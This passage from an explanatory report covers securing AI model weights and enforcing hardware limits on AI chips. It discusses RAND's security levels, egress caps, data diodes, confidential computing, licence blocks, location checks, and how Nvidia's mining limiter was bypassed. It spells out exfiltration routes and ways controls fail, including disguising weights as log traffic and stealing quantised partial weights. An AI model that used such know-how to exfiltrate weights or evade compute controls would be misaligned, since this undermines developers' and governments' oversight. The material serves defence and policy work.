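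Separate hardware also appears to offer limited protection against attackers who pose as legitimate users. In 83% of Mandiant's cases, the attackers got in by exploiting identity, for instance by using stolen passwords or by phoning a help desk and pretending to be an employee. A separate device that accepts instructions from anyone logged in as an administrator would have accepted them from these attackers too. To stop such attacks, Google recommends another kind of hardware, a physical security key that employees need to log in.

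## Hardware protection for model weights

Anthropic already requires the kind of physical security key that Google recommends. The protections that developers have publicly described for their weights are mostly software, and this key is one of the few that use separate hardware.

### Developers' present controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company added when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical key, write a justification, and get a second person to approve the request in real time. The permission expires automatically. Company laptops run only programs on an allow-list. Engineers must cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code. Some changes need extra reviews, and Claude helps with the routine reviews. Central logs trigger alerts.

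Anthropic calls its egress limits the more experimental control. In 2025 they were "preliminary", and the company expected to lower them until a thief would find it very hard to remove a model before someone noticed. Setting them up had already forced staff to find out how data was leaving the network. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company says it will keep improving these limits and its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

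OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists similar measures. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person's approval for access, and keeps detailed logs. Staff who work with a model's parameters use a rate-limited interface. Programs that run models have restricted access to outside networks by default.

Nearly all of these controls are settings. An administrator can add a name to an access list, and someone with the right account can stop a log. The two-person rule depends on a program that requires a second approval, and whoever maintains that program can grant an exception. An egress limit in an ordinary router is a number in a configuration file. Even the physical key protects nothing unless a login server requires it. Anthropic's list of remaining work in 2025 included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls",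 so staff had evidently left gaps in some controls on purpose.

Anthropic designed this standard to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded states that target the company specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. The standard may therefore not cover the administrators best placed to loosen a control. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argues that the company probably falls short of even this standard. Outsiders can't settle that without seeing the configuration.

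### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a 2024 report on securing model weights. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main hardware measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Computers with a built-in check on their start-up software |
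| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Physical security keys for login |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Separate machines for weights, with an isolated network as one option |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Physical caps on outgoing data, confidential computing, single-purpose chips at every outside connection, one-way links for logs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or tamper-resistant devices that hold the weights themselves |

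RAND turns to separate hardware at SL4, where at critical points "any software assurances or general-purpose hardware are no longer considered trusted". This applies Anderson's 1972 argument to data centres. Below SL4, RAND mostly tries to make software harder to misuse. At SL3, for example, a two-person rule must have no "force submit" button that lets one person skip the second approval.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels therefore rest on informed opinion about what should work, and nobody has tested them the way NIST tested write blockers.

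In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and later publications suggest it is still some way off. Developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to a data centre talk, *Security*, by a member of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works towards that level. RAND rules this out from SL2 upwards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the Task Force's draft standard, covers the measures that take years to prepare, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. RAND's lead author now wants a national programme to reach SL5 and lists hardware security first among its needs (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

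Cost and competition slow the adoption of hardware protection for model weights. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives a RAND security level as an example. The commentator Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company names SL4 in its policy's recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic (2026) has also published a safety roadmap, which shows how its plans have changed. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done little work on the corresponding physical security. The update doesn't say how much productivity was lost. A figure would be useful because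 RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to reduce productivity a lot.

### Read-only storage and signed weights

The closest counterpart to a write blocker is storage that a server can read but not change. A developer copies an approved model onto a drive and connects the drive to the server through a write blocker, or uses a write-once medium. An intruder on the server then cannot alter the file, even with an administrator's password. To switch the protection off, someone has to go to the data centre and replace the device or the drive. RAND recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights, and frequently comparing the copies in use with that reference.

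Even with read-only storage, an intruder can tell the server to load a different file from somewhere else. The server can prevent this by checking a signature on the weights before loading them. The developer computes the model's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. The server will reject a file that differs from the signed model by even a single bit.

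The protection depends on where the check runs. If a program on the server performs it, an administrator can remove the program or swap the public key for another. If the chip's own circuitry performs it, the administrator would need the cooperation of whoever controls the key built into the chip, often its manufacturer. For the most sensitive systems, Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips that run only signed code. They also want developers to test a sample of new chips before accepting them, and to check that the chips reject unsigned code. This is sensible, because NIST ran the same kind of test on write blockers and often found tools that did less than their users might assume.

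Neither method covers the copy of the weights in the server's working memory. Anthropic is working on that gap by checking the model's outputs, which can reveal tampering but not prevent it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the company worries very sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training, so it wants to tie each output to a specific set of weights. By October, Anthropic had a prototype running on its live service. It now signs all the tokens that travel between its internal systems, which has caught one harmless error.

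Under SB 53, tampering with a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic would drop that condition and count any deliberate, malicious change to a covered model's weights (Anthropic, 2026).

### One-way links and single-purpose chips

Read-only storage does not prevent copying, so a developer needs other devices to control what data leaves. The strictest is a one-way link, or data diode, which is typically a fibre-optic connection with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Data cannot travel backwards because the receiving end has no hardware to send it. An attacker could not get around this with a password and would have to get someone to install another cable.

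A one-way link into a secure area lets engineers send in code and training data but lets nothing out. This could suit a training run, at least until the finished model has to leave, but it cannot support a service that sends answers to customers. The receiver also cannot confirm to the sender that data arrived, so the sender has to repeat the data or add error-correction data.

RAND recommends a link in the opposite direction at SL4, to carry logs from the secure area to a separate network. An intruder in the secure area can't edit log entries that have already been sent, but could use the same link to send out the weights disguised as log entries. RAND's cap on outgoing data covers every network connection, so it would have to include this one. What a one-way link protects therefore depends on its direction, and an inbound link installed backwards by mistake would let data out of the secure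 area.

For connections that must carry traffic both ways, RAND recommends chips that accept only a few kinds of request, such as a question for the model, and cannot run other programs. These chips are very similar to a hardware write blocker with an allow-list. RAND suggests using either application-specific chips or field-programmable gate arrays. Manufacturers permanently fix the function of an application-specific chip, so nobody can later loosen its restrictions or correct a mistake in them. Engineers can reload the circuit design of a field-programmable gate array, which makes mistakes easier to correct but also lets someone change the restrictions.

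All of this is still mostly on paper as far as model weights are concerned. Other industries have used one-way links for years.

### Fixed-rate network devices

A developer that has to let some data out can limit how fast it leaves. RAND proposes doing this physically at SL4, for instance with cables that have limited bandwidth. It suggests capping the yearly total at perhaps 5% of the size of the weights, though it says the exact threshold needs more research. Thiergart and colleagues also require a physical cap, because it limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft.

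To raise the limit of a slow cable, someone has to enter the building and replace the cable. A rate-limiting device with a management password is less secure, because anyone who has the password can change the limit from a keyboard. Anthropic has used egress limits since 2025, but does not describe them as physical in its published account.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Stealing it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, a thousand times slower, it would take about 93 days. RAND's 5% cap would allow 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits per second, so the theft would take 20 years.

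A thief does not need the whole terabyte, however. Developers routinely shrink models by rounding each weight to fewer bits, and RAND advises assuming that a thief will round to four bits, because models still work fairly well at that precision. Many large models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which handle each token, so even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. The table gives the time needed to steal each version at a constant rate.

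| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At RAND's 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at one byte | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| All weights at four bits | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the weights at four bits | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | 2.5 years |

RAND expects more tricks of this kind and recommends setting the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. If a developer calculated its cap from the full terabyte, even a correctly installed device would have the wrong limit built in, the same sort of error as an out-of-date block-list.

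Limiting bandwidth is harder when a model serves many customers. If each customer receives 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token, each needs 1,600 bits per second. A 1-megabit connection could then serve 625 customers at once, while RAND's 5% cap would allow about eight. A popular service answering 100,000 people at once would need 160 megabits per second. A thief who took over that entire connection could copy the full terabyte in 14 hours, or the 125-gigabyte version in under two.

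A thief who used the entire connection would cut off every customer and be noticed. A more careful thief might use 1% of it. The terabyte would then take 58 days and the smaller version about a week, and the operator would have to spot a 1% rise in traffic on a service whose demand changes by the hour. At this scale, the cap mainly gives monitoring software more time to detect the theft.

Developers can set a lower cap if they reduce their legitimate traffic. Sending each token as a number from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits instead of 32, which roughly halves the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the secure area, and moving programs that need a lot of data into that area. Dividing the service among ten secure areas, each with its own slow cable, would not help much against an intruder who controlled all ten and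 could leak a different tenth of the model from each.

A cap is more practical inside the company, where fewer people need output. One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a server that accepts any program from researchers but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. RAND also mentions giving approved researchers a quota of 1 gigabyte a month each, with at most 50 accounts. Even with this quota, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take the 125-gigabyte version in two and a half months.

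The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Going by the numbers, both groups could be right, the first about research and the second about a mass-market service.

A cap also does little to protect small secrets such as encryption keys. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar point about the methods behind a model, some of which an employee could give away in a brief conversation.

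### Hardware security modules

Small secrets can get past a cap, so developers need another way to protect the keys that decrypt their weights. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. To protect a terabyte of weights, a developer encrypts the file with one key and has the module encrypt that key with a second one, which never leaves the device. A server that needs the weights sends the encrypted key to the module, which decrypts and returns it only if the server has permission.

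Keeping the master key in a hardware module protects encrypted weights from a thief who steals the disks, a backup or a copy of the encrypted file. It does not stop an intruder on a permitted server, because the module will answer that server's requests as usual, and the weights and their decryption key will then be in the server's memory. Nobody can extract the master key with an administrator's password, but whoever manages the module's list of permitted servers can add one, so a careless entry defeats the protection even though the device itself is sound.

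Banks and the certificate authorities that vouch for websites have used these modules for decades. OpenAI lists "hardware-backed security" among the protections for its overseas projects, but the phrase could refer to anything from login keys to modules like these.

RAND's most ambitious proposal is to enlarge the module to hold the weights themselves. The device would answer questions and perform some kinds of further training, but it would have no command for releasing the weights, and its circuitry would enforce that limit. RAND considers this approach far more robust than its other proposals and, in particular, "less vulnerable to configuration errors." Practitioners make nearly the same argument for hardware write blockers, and neither they nor RAND provide error counts.

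RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It compares the problem to protecting the secret keys of the authorities that certify websites, which must also be available at scale without ever leaking. But a model is far larger than a key and can fill the memory of a dozen or more chips that constantly exchange data. The designers would have to decide how one device passes weights to another when demand grows, and how to stop users from reconstructing the weights through many small training requests. The details also needed more work, since RAND specifies the enclosure by "Security Level 6" of a US government standard that has only four levels.

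### Confidential computing on AI chips

A less drastic solution is to protect the weights while an ordinary AI chip uses them. Confidential computing runs a program in an area of a processor that the machine's own administrator cannot read. For model weights, it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs a statement of the result with its key. This statement is called an attestation.
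3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If both are correct, it sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.
4. The encrypted weights travel through the host computer to the chip, which decrypts them in memory that the host cannot access.
5. The chip encrypts its answers before passing them back.

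This stops a cloud provider's administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, from copying the weights out of memory. An administrator can usually start the machine with the feature switched off, but the attestation will then be missing or wrong, and the key server should refuse to send the key. Whoever runs the key server now decides which programs get the key. If that person approves a program that can print out the weights, or forgets to require an attestation, the chip no longer protects the weights. RAND therefore adds the condition that the approved code must output only the model's answers.

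The experts in RAND's study agreed more about this technology than about almost anything else. Most considered it a major improvement, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. In April 2025, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the existing versions still did not work across several chips at once, though Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would. This limitation was serious because a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips to fit in memory.

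Thiergart and colleagues point out that this next generation, called Blackwell, still falls short of SL5. Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in the main processor can expose the AI chip too. A research design called Ascend-CC removes this dependence. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop, and researchers with access to the hardware have defeated several products. An attacker might also combine individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights.

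It is hard to say how much confidential computing slows a developer's systems. A search found no measurement by a leading developer on its own models. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of using confidential computing throughout model development as a possible project, but the two projects it chose in April were an isolated network and the verification of outputs. The slowdown should depend mostly on how much encrypted data has to move. A chip running a trained model loads the weights once and then exchanges short texts, so the slowdown should be small. Training should slow more, because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates and would have to encrypt every one.

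### Weights that only named devices can decrypt

If every chip has its own key, a developer can encrypt the weights for particular chips. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the aim of keeping the weights encrypted until they are on the chip and allowing only chips that belong to authorised parties to decrypt them. A thief who copied the file could not use it without one of those chips.

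With this protection, a developer could send a model to a data centre abroad and still control where it runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a separate processor that would encrypt weights before they leave the AI chip. The encryption might also ensure that the receiving device runs the model only with certain safeguards in place. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys.

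The developer can still undo the protection by adding a chip to the list, and so can an attacker who gains control of the list. The manufacturer, which installs the chips' identities, could also undermine it by issuing a false one. If the authorised chips fail or erase their keys, the weights are lost unless the developer has another copy. Keeping a spare key in a safe would prevent this but would give thieves a new target, and RAND's SL5 rules out any such means of recovery. Developers would probably keep a spare anyway, because some models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

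Both proposals describe what chips could do. Current AI chips can already sign attestations and decrypt data, but neither document reports a developer that protects all copies of its weights in this way.

### Training has to write and serving has to read

A developer must both read and write model weights, so it could not operate with a device that blocked all reading or all writing. This rules out a simple copy of the forensic device, but not hardware that permits only certain kinds of reading or writing.

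A training run periodically saves a complete copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint can be a new file, so storage that allows new files but blocks changes to existing ones would let training continue and would protect every earlier version against sabotage. RAND already recommends logs that work this way, starting at SL2. The drawback is that this takes a lot of storage. A run that saved a one-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 checkpoints, or more than 2 petabytes, so somebody would need permission to delete the old ones. That permission is a good candidate for a two-person rule with physical keys, because deletions can wait until a second person is available.

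Read access is harder to restrict. Customers need only text, so a device in front of the model can block all other output. Researchers need more access, and RAND suggests an interface through which they can run a model and train it further without seeing the weights. Such an interface is hard to design. If it includes a function that returns a single weight, someone could extract all the weights by calling it a trillion times. Researchers can also extract weights by choosing their own measure of the model's error and reading the result. Popular programs for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights and would fail RAND's test.

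Thiergart and colleagues respond by proposing that training, serving and research on the weights all take place inside the barrier. The work would run in a "weight enclave", a group of machines in one building that runs only signed code and has a physical cap on how much data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. At 1 megabit per second, a single terabyte-sized update would take 93 days to reach another site. Their best alternative, which they call speculative, is to carry the updates between buildings once a day.

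People still decide which programs to sign for the enclave. RAND suggests a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code around the weights takes effect, so that colleagues have time to object. A tired reviewer can still approve a bad program, and the misconfigured training runs at Anthropic would presumably have carried valid signatures. The cap would limit how much of the model a wrongly approved program could send out before someone found it, but it would not have prevented the misconfigured runs.

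## Hardware limits on AI chips

Limits on compute, unlike locks on weights, often have to restrict the chip's owner. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, tried such a limit in 2021, though its purpose was to stop cryptocurrency mining.

### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Miners earn cryptocurrency by having a computer repeat a fixed calculation as fast as possible, which graphics cards do well. By early 2021, miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to get one. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced Nvidia's response a week before its RTX 3060 card went on sale on 25 February. The card's driver, the program the operating system uses to control it, would look for signs of the calculation used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and, if it found them, roughly halve the mining speed. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards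 without display outputs.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021), an Nvidia spokesman said that a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's own firmware) prevented users from getting round this limit by installing a different driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes a similar assurance, but points out that Nvidia applied the limit in software. The chip and its firmware checked that the driver came from Nvidia, and the driver recognised mining and slowed it down.

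The limit lasted less than three weeks. In March, Nvidia released driver 470.05 to developers and Windows testers, accidentally including internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, reports that mining speed rose from 21.7 million calculations a second with the standard driver to 41 million with the new one. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and these had no expiry date.

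Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the hardware did not help because Nvidia had signed the driver, so the card accepted it. The signature check correctly established who had made the driver, but it did not test whether the driver still contained the mining limit. The driver failed to enforce the limit because of a mistake in Nvidia's release process. Loading a bridge's firmware onto a write blocker is the same kind of mistake. The damage was not total, since some other checks in the driver still worked and large mining operations preferred Linux to Windows.

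Nvidia restored the limit with driver 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, and extended an updated version to almost all of its RTX 30 cards. This time outsiders defeated it, starting in August 2021, when the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered 70% of full speed. By 8 May 2022, the software had reached full speed on all but two of the limited models (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022)). Eleven days later, it reached 90% of full speed on those two, which had a newer version of the limit (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022)).

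NiceHash published few technical details, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) mentions that the software required a recent Nvidia driver, so it evidently did not need a forged driver to pass the signature check. The weak layer was probably mining detection, which worked like a block-list with a single entry. Miners also had good reason to persist, since Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day, or $5,000 a day for someone with a thousand of them.

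Nvidia seems to have dropped the limit later. TechPowerUp reports that driver 522.25 removed it without mention in the release notes, though the evidence is one user's test of one card.

### Licences that run out

Governments would need something sturdier for AI chips. One idea is a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* contains the most detailed design, which works roughly like this:

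1. A circuit on the chip generates a random number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice.
2. The licensing authority signs a message that contains this number and an allowance of computation.
3. A small security block on the chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds the allowance to its count, then reduces the count as the chip works.
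5. When the count reaches zero, the block halts the piece of logic it controls, and the chip stops working properly.

Petrie would spread thousands of these blocks across each chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer engineer Samar Ansari reviews the design and puts each block at under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would add at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

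Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is barely enough once designers add protection against tampering. But even blocks three times as large would add only 1.5% to the chip, so space is not the main obstacle. The estimate leaves out the work of designing and testing a chip that can fail in 10,000 places if a licence check goes wrong.

RAND describes a gentler scheme called offline licensing, in which an expired licence cuts a chip to 1% of its performance. A training run that normally takes 12 days would then take more than three years. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers unlock extra features on Intel processors. Intel's product suggests that the basic idea is practical, although its customers are trying to get a feature they have paid for rather than escape a government's limit.

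### Counting operations

The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and data sent over its links. The cheapest way to limit compute would be to add a maximum, set by a licence, to the operation counter. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them.

Petrie's blocks would count in dedicated circuits instead. In both cases, someone still has to add up the totals from different chips without counting the same work twice. Ansari cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues, who found no working prototypes of on-chip limits and rated their readiness low.

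### Limits on linking chips

Large training runs need many chips that exchange data quickly, so another approach lets chips work normally on their own but prevents them from forming a large cluster. In RAND's "Fixed Set" design, a chip communicates at full speed only with a group of chips authorised in advance. One version, from a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, limits traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

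This would badly disrupt ordinary training, but newer methods exchange data much less often. INTELLECT-1 was trained on computers in different places that synchronised once every 38 minutes. At 1 gigabyte per second, a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes to send, so it could be synchronised on such a schedule.

Start-ups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It is still unclear whether the methods can match the best conventional training. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would stop the largest AI training runs but not affect other large scientific computations, and without one a regulator would have to guess which limit to build into the chip.

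### Location checks

Export rules depend on where a chip is, which its owner may misreport. A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time taken.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server's request within 2 milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres from the server. Slow networks also delay answers, so the owner can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, a server in Singapore would wait at least 25 milliseconds for each answer. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from the approved place.

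Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari considers the most detailed, think several dozen servers would be enough to check chips' locations. They estimate that setting up and running the system would cost under $1 million over several years, far less than the chips themselves. They also mention "region locking", which would disable a chip that cannot prove where it is. Without such a lock, a location check only provides information that somebody has to act on.

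### Slowing a chip on demand

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), four Princeton researchers propose slowing a chip by restricting its access to data, because AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

In tests on a simulated A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, different restrictions slowed different stages of a model's work. The chip keeps recently used data in a store called the L2 cache. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced the speed at which the model read a prompt by up to 80%, but had almost no effect on the speed at which it wrote an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced writing speed by 80%, but had almost no effect on reading speed. An operator would have to use both restrictions to slow down a whole conversation.

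The four selected restrictions need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. The researchers rejected some cruder methods, such as slowing the clock of the chip's internal network, which cut reading speed by 87% but would affect every program on the chip.

These restrictions would be enforced fully in hardware, since no software could change them. But an owner could offset an 80% cut in speed by using five times as many chips. The researchers are more concerned with slowing an AI model that misbehaves while running, which would give people time to investigate. They leave open how to detect misbehaviour. The signal to slow down could come from a detector on the chip or be signed and sent by an outside authority.

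### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate processor in the AI chip's enclosure. This guarantee processor monitors every instruction and every transfer of data to or from the chip. It could record how many operations a training run used, compute hashes of the training data, and sign the record for an inspector. It could also require a licence, as Petrie's blocks do. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its keys and may also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

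FlexHEG resembles a hardware write blocker because everything has to pass through the checkpoint. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the checkpoint would slow the chip. FlexHEG's designers write that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and support only simple rules.

### Which proposals are firmware settings

People often describe all of these as hardware controls, but several would be settings in firmware or other software.

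| Proposal | Where the limit would be | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Firmware, using the chip's existing security features | A similar Intel product for unlocking features |
| Petrie's security blocks | Circuits throughout the chip | A circuit-level design |
| Operation limit using current counters | Firmware | The counters, but no limit |
| Limit on linking chips | The chip itself, or network equipment outside it | Fast links between chips, but no restriction |
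| Location check | Software, with a secret key in the chip | An Nvidia tool that estimates location |
| Slowing access to memory | Circuits on the chip | A simulation |
| FlexHEG | A separate processor with changeable rules | Designs |

A firmware limit can still be hard for the chip's owner to remove, because the H100 accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia could remove the limit with an update, either deliberately or by mistake, as it mistakenly did with driver 470.05. It could also use an update to correct a limit that turned out to be wrong. The public key in Petrie's design cannot be changed after manufacture, so anyone who stole the matching private key could issue valid licences for every chip with that public key.

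### Feasibility ratings and timetable

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, including many that need no change to the chip. "Deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. Engineers could build "near-term" ones without fundamental research. Mechanisms that need research and development (R&D) are plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones are only concepts. Many mechanisms have an easier and a harder version, so the table lists them by the rating of the easier one.

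| Rating of the easier version | Mechanisms | Ratings of harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable (9) | Cloud providers' records; software that recognises training; electricity monitoring; trade data on chips; physical inspections; refusal of cloud service; export controls; reporting rules for large training runs; controls on chipmaking equipment | Near-term: recognising training despite evasion, identifying AI work from electricity use, a registry of chips, control of all chip production. R&D: licences enforced in hardware |
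| Near-term (4) | Identity checks on customers; location checks in software; remote licensing with existing chip security; limits on cluster size outside the chip | R&D: tamper-resistant location checks, licensing that withstands a hostile state. Speculative: limits on links in the chip itself |
| R&D (6) | Counting operations on the chip; attestation of a training run; cryptographic proof of training; FlexHEG; off-switches; remote slowing or shutdown | Speculative: political acceptance of remote shutdown |
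| Speculative (1) | Training runs that start only when several parties sign | None |

The nine deployable mechanisms are records, inspections and legal controls, and none of them changes how a chip works. A treaty between states that distrust each other would benefit most from counting chip operations, proof of training and off-switches, but all three still need research and development.

The ratings come from a review of published work, not laboratory tests. Ansari chose the more pessimistic rating where sources disagreed. The Princeton design appeared three months later and is not among the 20, though it would presumably count as R&D too.

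Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The total is five and a half to eight years, so work that started in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034.

The delay matters because these proposals depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the relevant generations. If China or others build enough of their own, no outside government will be able to require a guarantee processor in their chips. Strict export controls could speed this up by giving China more reason to develop its own industry.

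### What chipmakers have shipped

Nvidia's chips have counters, signed firmware and confidential computing, which developers can use to protect weights, but these features are not a government limit on compute. Nvidia's RTX 5090D, a graphics card for the Chinese market, is closer to such a limit. Tom's Hardware reports that it limits AI and mining performance and blocks the use of several cards together.

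Nvidia's main product of this kind for data centres is a software tool called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced the tool, which lets customers monitor their chips at different sites, in December 2025 (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). On 30 November 2026, it said that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the tool is free and Nvidia presents the requirement as a measure against smuggling.

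Nvidia's location verification tool estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date. It also cites CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually identify the country, but not near a border, and much of Singapore is within 20 miles of Malaysia.

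Fleet Intelligence is monitoring software that the operator has to install, so a smuggler can leave it off. A missing signal is still useful if Nvidia knows which chips it sold to whom and asks why one has stopped reporting. This is a reasonable way to catch companies that resell chips, but it does not stop the chips from working after they are moved.

### The US Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill as drafted would accept location signals from the chips, but it would also accept facility inspections or company statements, neither of which involves the chip itself.

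The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes his account more believable, at least for estimating location.

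Congressional leaders want to pass the bill as part of the annual defence act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections in July, when lawmakers were adding the bill and two other export-control measures to the act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but on 4 December Congress had not yet published or passed the combined bill.

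According to Faisal, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. It would not require an off-switch or a limit on operations. If the act passes, the first mandatory control on exported AI chips will probably be a way to locate them.

### Cost

Chipmakers would have to pay for the design work, and their customers might get slower chips. Supporters reply that the added circuits are tiny and that much of the technology already exists. The Princeton researchers reused standard parts of chip design to keep costs down, and Petrie's 0.5% figure also supports the supporters' argument.

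This reply is convincing for location checks and for slowing a chip, but not yet for FlexHEG, because nobody has published the overhead of passing all data through a second processor. Replacing chips is another expense, because if cryptographers find a weakness in a signature method that a chipmaker has built permanently into the circuitry, the only complete repair is a new chip.

### Abuse of a shut-off

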